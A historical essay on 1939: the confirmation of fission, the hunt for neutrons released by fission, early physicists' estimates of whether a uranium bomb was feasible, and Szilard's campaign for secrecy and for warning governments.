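Meitner and Frisch called the process "fission" in *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons*, published on 11 February. Frisch borrowed the word from a biologist, who used it for the division of bacteria. They wrote that the fragments would have too many neutrons for their size and that beta decay would correct this, as it does for most of the surplus. They did not mention that a few neutrons might escape, which a chain reaction depends on.

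### Frisch's pulses, and the news in America

George Placzek, a physicist then visiting Copenhagen, did not believe any of it, and his doubts prompted Frisch to look for the fragments directly. Each fragment should have up to 100 MeV of energy, about twenty times that of the alpha particles uranium emits naturally. It should lose this energy within a few millimetres of air, producing about 3 million ion pairs.

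In *Physical Evidence for the Division of Heavy Nuclei under Neutron Bombardment*, Frisch (1939) reports lining an ionization chamber with uranium and setting the counter to ignore pulses below 500,000 ion pairs, far more than a single alpha particle makes. With a radium and beryllium neutron source one centimetre away, he counted about 15 large pulses a minute. With either the neutrons or the uranium removed, he counted none in several hours. The count rose in proportion to the strength of the source. If the large pulses had been small ones coinciding, it would have risen faster. The largest pulses corresponded to at least 70 MeV, and he calculated that the particles had an atomic weight of at least about 70. When he moved the source back and surrounded it with paraffin wax, which slows neutrons, the count for uranium doubled.

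Frisch saw the first pulses on Friday 13 January, repeated the experiment over the next three days, and posted both papers to London at about five in the morning on the 17th. He waited until the 22nd to write to Bohr, who had sailed for America. He explained in March that the experiment had seemed to him "just additional evidence of a discovery already made".

The delay mattered because Bohr had promised to say nothing until the papers were in press, but had forgotten to tell his travelling companion, Léon Rosenfeld, about the promise. On 16 January, the evening they landed, Rosenfeld described the discovery to a physics club at Princeton. John Dunning, Eugene Booth and Francis Slack saw the pulses at Columbia University in New York on the night of the 25th, unaware that Frisch had done so first. The next day Bohr and Enrico Fermi, who had just moved from Rome to Columbia, announced the news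 at a small conference on low-temperature physics in Washington. Merle Tuve of the Carnegie Institution, one of the organisers, immediately asked two colleagues to look for the fragments. They spent two days fixing leaks in their accelerator and showed Bohr and Fermi the pulses on the 28th. Physicists at Johns Hopkins University confirmed fission the same day.

Nobody had told the physicists at Berkeley about fission. Luis Alvarez read about it in the San Francisco Chronicle while having his hair cut, and hurried out before the barber had finished. Within a day he and Kenneth Green had also seen the pulses from fission fragments. Fission was easy to confirm once people knew what to look for. Physicists at Columbia soon measured the kinetic energy of the main fragments at about 175 MeV, close to what Meitner and Frisch had calculated.

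### How quickly people thought of power and bombs

The best evidence of first reactions is what people wrote in those weeks, such as Dunning's laboratory notebook, which Badash and colleagues quote. On the night of 25 January he wrote, "Here is real atomic energy!" The next day he added that "secondary neutrons are highly important", because they might make the reaction self-sustaining. He also wrote that he had thought of such a reaction since 1932–35 as a "main hope" for releasing atomic energy. This entry is good evidence of what he understood in 1939 but weaker evidence of what he had thought several years earlier. On 27 January he recorded that the group had agreed to keep quiet because of the international implications.

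Also on 25 January, Szilard wrote to Lewis Strauss, a New York banker with whom he had been trying to raise money for an accelerator. In the extract that the Atomic Heritage Foundation prints, he compared the Princeton physics department to "a stirred-up ant heap". He thought nuclear power would probably cost too much to be worthwhile, but the discovery might lead to large-scale production of radioactive elements and "unfortunately also perhaps to atomic bombs". It revived the hopes and fears he had had in 1934 and 1935 and had since nearly abandoned. (Strauss later chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission and told the public that nuclear electricity would be too cheap to meter.)

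Szilard also told Strauss that nobody he had spoken to seemed to have noticed this side of the discovery. Eugene Wigner, who was at Princeton, remembered some forty years later that "we immediately recognized" it could mean very good and very bad things. Szilard's letter is better evidence than Wigner's memory of what people at Princeton thought, though Szilard may not have asked everyone, and the letter would be a poor guide to physicists in general. At Columbia, Dunning wrote his first notebook entry on the day Szilard wrote the letter.

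At Berkeley, Alvarez told J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's leading theorist, what he had heard. As Alvarez remembered it, Oppenheimer "proved" that fission was impossible, using the argument about electrical barriers. A few hours later he looked at the pulses, and within minutes he suggested that neutrons should come out as well. He was soon talking about power plants and bombs. Alvarez may have exaggerated the speed of this change in his memoir, but Oppenheimer's letters support the rest of the account. He mentioned explosives in a letter to Robert Serber at the University of Illinois, and in February he speculated about a uranium explosion in a letter to another physicist. In early February Ernest Lawrence, who ran the laboratory, wrote to colleagues around the world that "for obvious reasons" his staff wanted to know whether neutrons came out. He thought useful nuclear energy might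 not be so far off after all.

Not everyone saw the possibility of a chain reaction. Frisch recalled that he had not even considered that fission might release neutrons. Meitner had, but she did not think of a chain reaction either. When Christian Møller, a colleague in Copenhagen, suggested one, Frisch replied that there could not be enough neutrons, because otherwise uranium deposits would not exist. Rutherford had reassured Arthur Smithells with a similar argument. Frisch's has the same gap, since the survival of natural deposits does not rule out a chain reaction in purified uranium. (French scientists discovered in 1972 that a deposit at Oklo in Gabon had sustained a slow chain reaction about two billion years ago.) Nuclear physicists at the California Institute of Technology, who were busy with light elements, heard the news of fission from Oppenheimer and treated it as a purely scientific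 matter.

Fermi quickly thought of the chain reaction. According to one account, which the historian Spencer Weart repeats in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), he roughly calculated the hole that a kilogram of exploding uranium would make in Manhattan. But he thought a chain reaction was unlikely because he doubted that a splitting nucleus would release enough neutrons to sustain it. His doubt was reasonable in January, when nobody had yet detected any neutrons from fission.

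Newspapers reported the discovery within days. Thomas Henry of Washington's Evening Star had dropped in on the conference by what he called "dumb luck", and his front-page report on 28 January announced the most powerful atomic blast yet achieved. It added that the discovery had "at present no significance" as a source of power. A New York Times editorial suggested that Rutherford and Millikan might have been wrong. Newsweek recalled Einstein's remark about shooting birds in the dark.

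Badash and colleagues believe that the first article to connect fission with explosives appeared in Science News Letter on 11 February, the same day as Meitner and Frisch's paper. The magazine told readers to discount any prophecy that the experiments might blow the world "to bits", and explained that fission still used more energy than it released because most of the neutrons were wasted. Like Rutherford's objection of 1936, this argument was sound as long as experimenters had to supply all the neutrons.

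### Looking for the neutrons

Whether fission could sustain a chain reaction would depend on how many neutrons it released, if any. Suppose each fission releases ν neutrons on average, and a fraction p of them split other nuclei. Each round of fissions is then νp times as large as the last, so the reaction grows if νp is greater than 1 and dies out if it is less. Some neutrons are always lost, because they escape through the surface of the uranium or because impurities absorb them. Uranium nuclei can also absorb neutrons without splitting. One neutron per fission would therefore not be enough, and it mattered a great deal whether the number was nearer to one or to four.

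Richard Roberts and his colleagues at the Carnegie Institution were the first to find neutrons, but these came from the fragments' radioactivity over several seconds and were too few to sustain a chain reaction. Robert Potter, a science writer who knew the Columbia physicists, reported the finding on 24 February under a headline about an explosive chain reaction. He warned that these neutrons might not be enough, but quoted Fermi as saying that the possibility was certainly there. Two weeks later Science News Letter, which had dismissed the danger in February, ran *Exploding Uranium Atoms May Set off Others in Chain* (1939).

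The neutrons that mattered had to be released at the moment of fission, and they were hard to detect among the many neutrons that experimenters had to fire at the uranium to split any of it. In Paris, Frédéric Joliot, Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski measured how neutrons from a source spread through a solution of a uranium salt and through one without uranium. Far from the source, they found more neutrons in the uranium solution, even though uranium absorbs neutrons, so fission had to be adding new ones. They published this result in Nature on 18 March.

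Szilard and Walter Zinn, a physicist at Columbia, tried to distinguish the new neutrons from those of their source by speed. They used Szilard's 1934 method, a block of beryllium with a gram of radium, to produce neutrons of fairly low energy, then slowed these further with paraffin wax. The slow neutrons fell on 2.3 kilograms of uranium oxide. A helium-filled chamber nearby registered only fast neutrons. *Instantaneous Emission of Fast Neutrons in the Interaction of Slow Neutrons* (Szilard and Zinn, 1939) reports about 50 pulses a minute. The count fell to 5 when they put a sheet of cadmium, which absorbs slow neutrons, around the uranium. The other 45 pulses had to come from fast neutrons that the uranium released when slow ones struck it.

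To get from pulses to neutrons per fission, they needed to know how many nuclei were splitting. They replaced the helium chamber with one lined with uranium oxide and counted about 45 fissions a minute. Fragments can escape only from a thin surface layer, which they put at 0.13 grams, so for the whole sample

45 × 2,300 ÷ 0.13 ≈ 800,000 fissions a minute.

They corrected for the small share of neutrons that the helium chamber would detect and calculated about two neutrons per fission. They called this "only a rough estimate", mainly because they did not know exactly how readily helium registers neutrons of different energies. Fermi, Herbert Anderson and H. B. Hanstein found neutrons at Columbia by a different method, and the results agreed. Both Columbia groups had submitted their papers by 16 March, but the papers did not appear until 15 April, after an argument over whether to publish them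 at all.

A week later the Paris group published a figure of 3.5 neutrons per fission. The correct average is about 2.5, so the Paris figure was too high and Columbia's figure of two was a little too low. If each fission releases two neutrons, more than half of them must split another nucleus for the reaction to grow. With 3.5, fewer than a third must. The Paris figure meant that a chain reaction could lose more of its neutrons and still grow, so physicists who believed it had more reason to expect one. It was the Paris paper that led scientists in Germany and Britain to approach their governments.

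By late April 1939, physicists had reached the fourth and fifth of the six stages. They had a real substance that undergoes a suitable reaction, and measurements suggesting that the reaction could multiply. In May, Adler and von Halban (1939) wrote in *Control of the Chain Reaction involved in Fission of the Uranium Nucleus* that there were enough neutrons to make a self-perpetuating chain seem possible, and they discussed the danger that a system rich in uranium might explode.

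None of the groups had produced a chain reaction, though, and they had measured ν without knowing p. In a draft of *Instantaneous emission of fast neutrons in the interaction of slow neutrons* (1939) dated 13 March, Szilard and Zinn wrote that more than one neutron per fission did not necessarily mean that a chain reaction was possible, since uranium might capture too many neutrons without splitting. They left this passage out of the printed version, which does not mention chain reactions. Neutron capture was a serious concern if Bohr was right that slow neutrons split only the rare isotope uranium-235, because over 99 per cent of natural uranium would then absorb neutrons and contribute almost no fissions.

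No one knew whether a chain reaction would work without something to slow the neutrons down. In his *Memorandum* of 23 April 1939, Szilard considered it almost certain that each fission releases about two neutrons, but he listed a chain reaction with fast neutrons as a question that experiments still had to decide. Even a chain reaction with slow neutrons remained unproven that summer. In *Neutron Production and Absorption in Uranium* (1939), which the Physical Review received on 3 July, Anderson, Fermi and Szilard were still asking whether uranium emits more neutrons than it absorbs, and by how much.

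## Estimates of whether a bomb could be built, February to December 1939

By the end of April 1939, physicists in Paris and New York had found that fission released enough neutrons to make a chain reaction in uranium look possible. It was much less clear whether one could lead to a bomb. A physicist who called a bomb impossible that year might mean that uranium would never explode, that nobody could collect enough of the right kind of uranium, or that nobody could do it in time for the war that many expected. Each claim needs its own evidence. Niels Bohr thought uranium could explode but that nobody could realistically build a bomb, so he can be quoted as an alarmist or as a sceptic.

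### Why a rare isotope made a bomb look unlikely

In February, while visiting Princeton, Bohr proposed an explanation for why uranium and thorium react differently to neutrons. Fast neutrons split both elements, but slow neutrons split only uranium, which also absorbs neutrons of certain intermediate speeds without splitting. Bohr suggested that slow neutrons split uranium-235, one of uranium's two main isotopes, while the other, uranium-238, absorbs many of the slower neutrons and splits only when a fast one hits it.

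Nobody could test Bohr's idea directly, because nobody had any separated uranium-235. Physicists had learned its exact share of natural uranium, 0.7 per cent, only in January, when Alfred Nier of the University of Minnesota published his measurement. The following year, Nier separated enough of the isotope to confirm the idea, as Badash and colleagues relate.

Bohr's idea made a bomb of natural uranium seem less likely. A neutron leaves a splitting nucleus at high speed, and in natural uranium the next nucleus it hits is nearly always uranium-238. The neutron may split this nucleus, but more often it only loses speed. After a few collisions it is too slow to split uranium-238, which is then likely to absorb it.

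Experimenters could make a chain reaction more likely by surrounding the uranium with a material such as carbon, which slows neutrons quickly and lets more of them reach uranium-235. Szilard and Fermi used this method, which led to the first reactor in 1942. But a reaction that depends on slow neutrons does not make a bomb. Ord explains that its heat would drive the uranium apart too early, causing a fizzle.

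An atomic explosive therefore seemed to need uranium-235 with most of the uranium-238 removed. Isotopes of one element behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so separating these two meant using their difference in weight, which is little more than one per cent. Nobody had yet separated uranium isotopes in quantity.

At Princeton, Bohr discussed the prospects for a bomb with Eugene Wigner, George Placzek, Léon Rosenfeld, John Wheeler and others. He thought it preposterous to expect anyone to separate enough uranium-235. Wheeler recalled in 1967 that Bohr said, "It would take the entire efforts of a country to make a bomb." Badash and colleagues date the conversation to 16 April, though Wheeler gave 16 March in another account. Ord quotes another version, in which Bohr said that nobody could ever do it without turning the United States "into one huge factory".

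Other evidence shows that Bohr held this view in the spring, so the exact date and wording of the remark matter little. According to Weart, when Szilard and his friends consulted Bohr about keeping fission research secret, he doubted very much that fission could cause a devastating explosion. But in both versions of the remark, Bohr described what building a bomb would require and did not say that the laws of physics ruled it out. He seems to have assumed that no country would make the effort.

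Bohr's argument had a lasting influence. When Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls wrote to the British government about a uranium bomb in 1940, they began by mentioning earlier arguments "which seemed to exclude this possibility". *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (Shifman, 2020) reprints the passage. In Shifman's account, Frisch also told Peierls that Bohr had shown a bomb could not be built, but Shifman gives no source for the conversation, so the memorandum is better evidence.

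Bohr said that nobody could separate enough uranium-235 for a bomb, but nobody had published a calculation of how much a bomb would need.

### The debate in Washington

The American Physical Society met in Washington at the end of April, and the possibility of a uranium explosion attracted reporters. Bohr told the meeting that a chain reaction in pure uranium-235 was theoretically possible and could destroy everything for many miles around a laboratory. Lars Onsager of Yale had suggested a way of separating isotopes that, if it worked well, might supply enough uranium-235 to wreck all of New York City.

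Bohr's statements in Washington and at Princeton sound contradictory because he was answering different questions. At Princeton he had considered whether anyone could obtain pure uranium-235, and in Washington he described what it would do if someone had it. Newspaper readers would have learned mostly about the explosion.

Wendell Furry, a physicist at Harvard, agreed that a mass of the isotope a yard across would "tear a very large hole in the landscape", but he thought this very unlikely. He called the idea of blowing up the whole world "eyewash". The others at the meeting seem to have shared his view of that idea, but they disagreed about whether a bomb was practical. Badash and colleagues found no record of anyone raising a moral objection to such a weapon.

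The Washington Post's headline, "Physicists here debate whether experiments will blow up 2 miles of the landscape," was fairly accurate. The New York Times ran "Vision earth rocked by isotope blast." A week later, its science writer William Laurence wrote that a tiny amount of uranium-235 would blow a hole in the earth 100 miles in diameter, with a crater reaching halfway to Philadelphia. He admitted that separating the isotope would be difficult, but quoted the physicist Arthur Compton, who was hopeful that somebody could do it. A reader who compared Laurence's crater with Furry's hole might reasonably have concluded that the whole subject was newspaper exaggeration.

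After the Paris group published its neutron count, the Soviet physicist Igor Tamm reacted much as Bohr had in Washington. He reportedly told some students that the discovery "means a bomb can be built that will destroy a city", with a radius of destruction of perhaps ten kilometres. The remark comes from a book published in 1976, so the wording is uncertain. If Tamm did say "can be built", he was making a claim about what engineers could make, not just what uranium might do, and he didn't mention the difficulty that had stopped Bohr.

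Siegfried Flügge made the most careful public case that uranium could explode. He worked in Berlin at the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Chemistry, where Hahn and Strassmann had discovered fission. On 9 June he published a review of the world's research, "Can nuclear energy be utilized for practical purposes?" He calculated that in a large enough mass, all the available uranium would be transformed in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. He concluded that the result would be "an exceedingly violent explosion".

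Other physicists could check Flügge's calculation, unlike Frédéric Joliot's 1935 prediction or the crater Laurence described. But Flügge assumed a mass already large enough for the reaction to grow, so his figure for the reaction's speed did not show whether anyone could assemble such a mass.

### From a ten-centimetre cube to forty tonnes

Estimates of a bomb's size varied enormously. On 5 February, within about a week of hearing of fission, Robert Oppenheimer wrote to the physicist George Uhlenbeck that a ten-centimetre cube of a uranium compound "might very well blow itself to hell". He was speculating, since nobody had yet detected the neutrons that such an explosion would need.

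Szilard expected a much bigger bomb. On 31 March he wrote to Victor Weisskopf, a physicist at Rochester, that a bomb using fast neutrons would very likely be "too heavy to be carried by aeroplane". He thought a boat could probably carry it easily, and that its destructive power would go "beyond imagination". The letter that Albert Einstein signed in August also describes a bomb arriving in a port by ship.

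Szilard's letter complicates Ord's statement that the American programme took two years to consider a fast-neutron bomb made of uranium-235, because Szilard was already thinking about fast neutrons in March 1939. But he expected a very heavy bomb, which suggests that he had ordinary uranium in mind and had not thought of using fast neutrons with separated uranium-235.

Francis Perrin, an associate of Joliot's in Paris, published the first numerical estimate of a critical mass on 1 May. His figure was 40 tonnes, or about 12 if a surrounding layer of other material sent escaping neutrons back. Later writers disagree about which material he meant. Ord gives the estimate as 44 tons of uranium-235, or 13 with a reflector. But *Francis Perrin's 1939 Analysis of Uranium Criticality*, by Reed, says it was for uranium oxide with the natural mixture of isotopes. Reed's *A reader Inquires* (2004) quotes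 the French sentence giving the 40-tonne figure and also connects it with the oxide.

Reed is more reliable here because he quotes Perrin's paper and has studied its physics. Ord's numbers appear to be the same, converted into American tons, so the two writers disagree only about the material. The difference matters for judging Perrin, who had not estimated the amount of uranium-235, the material in the Hiroshima bomb. If his figures had been for uranium-235, they would have been wildly wrong.

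(Perrin's paper also contains the earliest use of the term "critical mass" that Reed could find. A newspaper columnist had credited it to the historian Margaret Gowing in 1940, when she was an undergraduate studying economic history.)

Peierls, a German-born theorist at the University of Birmingham, took up the problem in June. He hesitated to publish his paper. In an interview thirty years later, he said the mathematics "wasn't very deep", but he had not wanted to draw attention to something so delicate. He decided to publish once he was convinced that a chain reaction in ordinary uranium was very unlikely. A bomb would then need a tangible quantity of separated uranium-235, and he thought it unlikely that anyone could produce it.

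Peierls's paper appeared that autumn and dealt with a chain reaction of fast neutrons in a pure isotope, the case that mattered for a bomb. Reed (2025) points out in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* that Peierls put no numbers into his formulae. Physicists had only rough values for how many neutrons each fission released and how readily neutrons split a nucleus. Peierls could have used them to estimate how much uranium-235 a bomb would need, but Bohr's argument gave him little reason to try. He considered separating the isotope improbable without knowing whether a bomb would take tons of it or a few pounds.

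Joliot's group in Paris also thought a bomb was unlikely for many years, if ever, and expected industrial power from uranium much sooner. Weart judges that they were entirely correct about bombs as people then imagined them, made of tons of natural uranium. He adds that nobody had yet seriously considered isolating a substantial quantity of uranium-235. That claim is slightly too strong, since Bohr's circle at Princeton discussed the idea that spring, though they seem to have dismissed it quickly.

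### Whether it could come in time for the war

In Britain, the Paris group's neutron count impressed G. P. Thomson of Imperial College London and Lawrence Bragg, who had succeeded Rutherford at Cambridge. According to Badash and colleagues, the odds seemed even for a source of power and far lower for an explosive. Thomson and Bragg still wanted the explosive investigated, because even a slim chance of one was serious.

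Other advisers were more dismissive. Henry Tizard, the government's chief scientific adviser, believed that nobody could make a bomb. Frederick Lindemann, the Oxford physicist who advised Winston Churchill, agreed, although he and Tizard were rivals who usually disagreed. At Lindemann's urging, Churchill wrote to the Secretary of State for Air on 5 August to give the same advice. The two men may well have been relying on the same argument about separating isotopes, in which case their agreement added little, though an official might have taken it as strong confirmation because they were rivals.

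After the war began in September, British physicists had more urgent work, and uranium research was in danger of being dropped. That autumn James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron, then at Liverpool, was more open to the possibility of a bomb than Tizard and Lindemann, who considered the question closed. Badash and colleagues call his analyses "semi-optimistic".

American physicists mostly saw a bomb as a problem for the distant future. According to Badash and colleagues, they thought that the next generation would build it if anyone did. They doubted that anyone could isolate enough uranium-235 or bring a large enough mass together quickly. Some thought a weapon impossible but felt they had to prove it themselves, in case they were wrong and Hitler got one.

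Some of the evidence for these attitudes is weak. Badash and colleagues sent questionnaires to seventy scientists who had been active in 1939, and thirty-seven replied, more than forty years later. By then they all knew about Hiroshima, and some had worked on the bomb. People in that position might prefer to remember that a weapon had seemed remote when they started.

But physicists' actions in 1939 fit their later accounts. Fermi, who thought a bomb unlikely, left New York that summer to study cosmic rays in Michigan, and Peierls published his paper. Scientists also kept writing openly about a possible explosion, which they might have avoided if they had expected one within a few years. Frisch and the Princeton physicist Louis Turner both mentioned an explosive chain reaction in their reviews of the year's research, and Bohr discussed the destructive potential of fission in a public lecture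 in Copenhagen at the end of 1939.

By then physicists had completed only part of the sixth stage, which requires estimates of size, cost and time. Perrin had published an estimate of the size for natural uranium oxide, and Peierls had published a formula without numbers. Bohr's remark about the efforts of a whole country was the closest thing to an estimate of cost. Opinions about time were based on how hard it was to separate isotopes, and nobody had worked out a schedule.

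### How far out the estimates were

In early 1940 Frisch and Peierls used rough numbers to apply Peierls's formula to pure uranium-235. Their memorandum to the British government overturned the belief that a bomb would need tons of uranium. Britain's MAUD committee then studied whether a bomb could be built and reported in July 1941. The table compares the early estimates with what happened, using Ord's figures except those for Perrin's estimate, which come from Reed.

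| Estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Perrin, May 1939: 40 tonnes of natural uranium oxide, or 12 with a reflector | The bombs used uranium-235 and plutonium |
| Bohr, 1939: the efforts of an entire country | At its peak the American project took 0.4 per cent of national output and 0.2 per cent of the workforce |
| Frisch and Peierls, 1940: "a pound or two" of uranium-235 | Much too low |
| MAUD, 1941: 10 kilograms of uranium-235 for a bomb | The Hiroshima bomb used five or six times as much, though it would have worked with less |
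| MAUD, 1941: an explosion equal to 3,600 tons of TNT | About four times as large |
| MAUD, 1941: $20 million for a plant making ten bombs a year | More than 40 times as much |
| MAUD, 1941: $1.4 million to produce each bomb | About 70 times as much |

(Elsewhere in the same report, Ord puts the project's share of national output at about a two-thousandth, which is much less than 0.4 per cent.)

In 1939 physicists thought a bomb would need tons of uranium, which made it look hopeless. In 1940 and 1941 they underestimated both the material and the money required, which made a bomb look easier to build than it was. Ord says the uncertainty was so wide because the cost of a bomb depends on how much uranium-235 it needs, multiplied by the cost of separating each unit. In 1939 nobody had a good figure for either, so an error in one could multiply an error in the other.

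The estimate of a pound or two was far off, but it was much more useful than any earlier one. Reed attributes the error to Frisch and Peierls overestimating how readily uranium-235 splits. A government needed to know whether a bomb would take pounds or tons of it, because someone might separate pounds in wartime. Even five or six times the MAUD committee's later figure was far less than a ton.

Bohr was right that separating the isotope would take an enormous industrial effort, but it did not take an entire country. Separation accounted for about 60 per cent of the American project's budget, and when Bohr saw the scale of the work during the war, he joked that he had been right. Shifman calls him "perfectly right" apart from failing to foresee how hard people would work out of fear of Germany. That is generous, because the project employed one American worker in five hundred, which is a huge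 number of people for a single weapon but left the rest of the workforce to fight a world war.

Bohr's argument also assumed that uranium-235 was the only possible bomb material. In 1939 Emilio Segrè, at Berkeley, looked for element 93 in uranium exposed to neutrons and did not find it. Two other physicists at Berkeley found it in 1940, and early in 1941 a team there isolated plutonium, the element it decays into. Plutonium can also sustain an explosive chain reaction, and because it is a different element from uranium, chemists can separate the two by ordinary methods. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki used plutonium, so its makers did not have to separate uranium-235 from uranium-238.

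The sceptics came closest to being right about timing. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the United States exploded the first atomic bomb, so the weapon came too late for the European war that physicists had worried about in 1939. It was ready for use against Japan only because the American government had paid for the effort that Bohr thought no country would make.

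## Secrecy and warnings to governments in 1939

Most physicists doubted in 1939 that anyone could build a uranium bomb in time for the coming war, but they still had to decide whom to tell that it might be possible. Szilard wanted to tell friendly governments and keep the results from Germany. By early April, physicists in America, Britain and Denmark had agreed at his urging to stop publishing on chain reactions, but Joliot's group in Paris refused. Later that month the group published its estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, and within days scientists in Germany and Britain had contacted their governments.

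### Fermi, Rabi and the ten per cent chance

Szilard had been proposing secrecy since the mid-1930s. When he asked the British government to keep his chain-reaction patent secret, he warned of a small but real possibility of bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones. Weart relates that in 1935 Szilard suggested to Frederick Lindemann at Oxford that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only among themselves. He predicted that many people would think it premature to act "until it will be too late to take any action". British physicists were unenthusiastic because they thought his chain reaction was unworkable, which was true at the time, and suspected that he wanted to make money from his patents.

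After he heard about fission in January 1939, Szilard wanted to speak to Fermi and Joliot, whom he thought most likely to realise that it might release neutrons. But a fever kept him in bed for a week or more, and by then Fermi had already talked about a chain reaction at the Washington conference. Ord notes that Fermi, Joliot and Oppenheimer all thought of the possibility independently within about a week. Szilard therefore had little hope of keeping the idea secret, and could only try to keep back the measurements that would show whether it worked.

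In his recorded memoirs, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled asking the Columbia physicist I. I. Rabi to tell Fermi that work on a possible chain reaction should stay secret. Rabi reported that Fermi's answer was "Nuts!", and the two went to ask Fermi what he meant. Fermi said there was a remote possibility that fission released neutrons and that a chain reaction could be made. When Rabi asked what he meant by remote, Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote "if it means that we may die of it", and that he would get excited if a doctor gave him those odds of dying of pneumonia.

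Only Szilard reported this conversation, about twenty years later, so the figure and the wording may not be exact. But Fermi's doubts are well documented, and ten per cent was a defensible guess in early February, before anyone had detected the neutrons. Rabi disputed only Fermi's conclusion, because a danger that will probably never materialise can still be worth guarding against if it is bad enough. Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while he himself took it to mean assuming the worst and preparing for it.

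Rabi's argument doesn't show which precaution to take, however. Fermi could have accepted that a ten per cent chance was serious and still thought that secrecy would fail or do more harm than good. He and Szilard were also about to try to reduce the uncertainty by experiment.

### Telegrams to Paris

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot that if fission released more than one neutron, a chain reaction might lead to bombs that would be extremely dangerous "in the hands of certain governments". He said he might cable in a few weeks to propose holding back publication. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was working on fission, but did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and Joliot's group assumed Szilard had dropped the idea. On 18 March they published their discovery that fission releases neutrons.

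The Columbia physicists finished writing up their own neutron experiments on 15 March, the day German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia, and sent the papers to the Physical Review the next day. Szilard and Edward Teller then met Fermi in Washington and argued for keeping the results secret. Fermi believed publication was basic to scientific morality, but said that this was a democracy and he would accept the wish of the majority. He agreed to have the journal delay the papers.

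After they learned of the French paper, Fermi said there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard answered that the French had not yet published the most important figure, the number of neutrons per fission. He argued that if the Americans withheld their results, Joliot would have to join them, because they could read his results but he could not read theirs. They left the decision to George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department, who took several weeks to decide.

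Szilard's friends used the time to recruit others. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, a close friend of Joliot's colleague Hans von Halban, cabled Paris with a more detailed plan. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would not print them until the danger had passed. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised to support the plan in Britain. The Carnegie Institution group agreed to withhold future papers, and the editor of the Physical Review also took part. Bohr thought a devastating explosion very unlikely, but he drafted a letter telling his institute in Copenhagen to check with him before publishing.

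Joliot's group cabled back in early April that the proposal was "very reasonable" but came too late. They had learned that Science Service, an American news agency, had told the press in February about the neutrons Richard Roberts had found at the Carnegie Institution. Szilard replied that Roberts had found only the delayed neutrons, which were harmless, and asked whether the French would hold back their papers as the Americans were doing. Joliot answered the same day that his opinion was "to publish now".

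Pegram decided that secrecy was hopeless, partly because of a misunderstanding, by Szilard's account. Rabi had visited the University of Illinois, found that Maurice Goldhaber knew about the Columbia results, and concluded that the news had already spread. But Goldhaber had heard about them from Szilard, who had sworn him to secrecy. The Columbia papers appeared on 15 April, and the French count of 3.5 neutrons per fission followed on 22 April.

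### Whether secrecy could have worked

Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy on principle, as Fermi did. Many scientists in the 1930s thought secrecy would slow research and distort it, because scientists find mistakes by criticising one another's published work. Bohr doubted that anyone could hide important results from military experts. The French pointed out that manuscripts passed around four countries would probably reach Germany and the Soviet Union, where physicists already understood why fission mattered.

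The French also hoped to develop nuclear power, and they might have trouble raising money for it if somebody else published first. They doubted that every laboratory would keep to an agreement not to publish, especially when only two refugees loosely connected to the Columbia group had proposed it to them. Weart thinks they would have found it more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them.

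Both Fermi and the French wrongly believed that laboratories everywhere were looking for neutrons from fission. According to Weart, only the groups in Paris and at Columbia were doing these experiments. Secrecy therefore depended on far fewer people than either group supposed, and they might have kept the neutron count from other countries for a while. They were much less likely to have kept it secret for years, since German and Soviet physicists could have measured it themselves once they thought to try.

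The best evidence for Szilard's side is that scientists in several countries read the French paper after 22 April and alerted their governments. Katja Grace studied his efforts for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is concerned with the risks of advanced AI. According to the summary in MIRI's *New report*, Grace blames Joliot's publication for causing several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. She also concludes that Szilard's efforts as a whole probably slowed the German project, though this may not have made much difference, because the Germans fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

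The publication helped Germany, but it also started the British research that later persuaded the United States to build a bomb. If Joliot had agreed to wait, the German and British programmes might both have started later, and nobody can say which side would have gained.

Szilard had more success in keeping results secret in 1940. That February he withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor. In the spring, Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured carbon's absorption of neutrons and found it very low, which made carbon suitable for a reactor. When Szilard suggested keeping the figure secret, Fermi lost his temper, but Pegram sided with Szilard this time and Fermi gave way. German scientists later measured carbon themselves, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might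 conceivably have changed the course of the war.

The carbon figure was easier to keep secret than the neutron count because only one laboratory had measured it and one department head could decide whether to publish it. By mid-1940 the physicist Gregory Breit had also set up a committee to review papers on fission before American journals printed them. France was falling to the German army, and scientists who would have objected to this review six months earlier now agreed to it. Wellerstein told Grace that the secrecy campaign was probably Szilard's most important contribution, because it got physicists used to such review and led to lasting institutions of secrecy.

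### The US Navy in March

American physicists went to their government before anyone had published the neutron count. Szilard recalled that Eugene Wigner came to New York soon after the Columbia experiments and told him, Fermi and Pegram that the matter was too serious for them to handle alone. On 16 March, the day the Columbia papers went to the Physical Review, Pegram wrote to Admiral Stanford Hooper at the Navy Department, according to the Naval Submarine League. Pegram thought an explosive with "a million times as much energy per pound" as any known one was unlikely, but said the possibility needed investigation.

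Fermi then went to Washington and spoke to naval and army officers and to scientists from the Naval Research Laboratory. He had the unpublished Columbia results, including a rough estimate of two neutrons per fission. According to a U.S. Naval Institute history of naval nuclear propulsion (1960), he mentioned the possibility of an explosive chain reaction but stressed that nobody had yet produced a chain reaction in uranium, and he encouraged the Navy to wait and see. Fermi later said that in March 1939 there was "little proof that we were not pursuing a chimera".

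The officers were not sure what to make of Fermi. Ross Gunn, a physicist at the Naval Research Laboratory, telephoned Merle Tuve at the Carnegie Institution afterwards to ask "Who is this man Fermi?" and whether he was a Fascist.

Gunn was still interested, though more in submarines than in bombs. Submarine engines of the time needed air, but a uranium power plant would not, so it could let a submarine stay underwater indefinitely. Three days after Fermi's talk, the laboratory's director, Admiral Harold Bowen, recommended that the Navy help pay for research.

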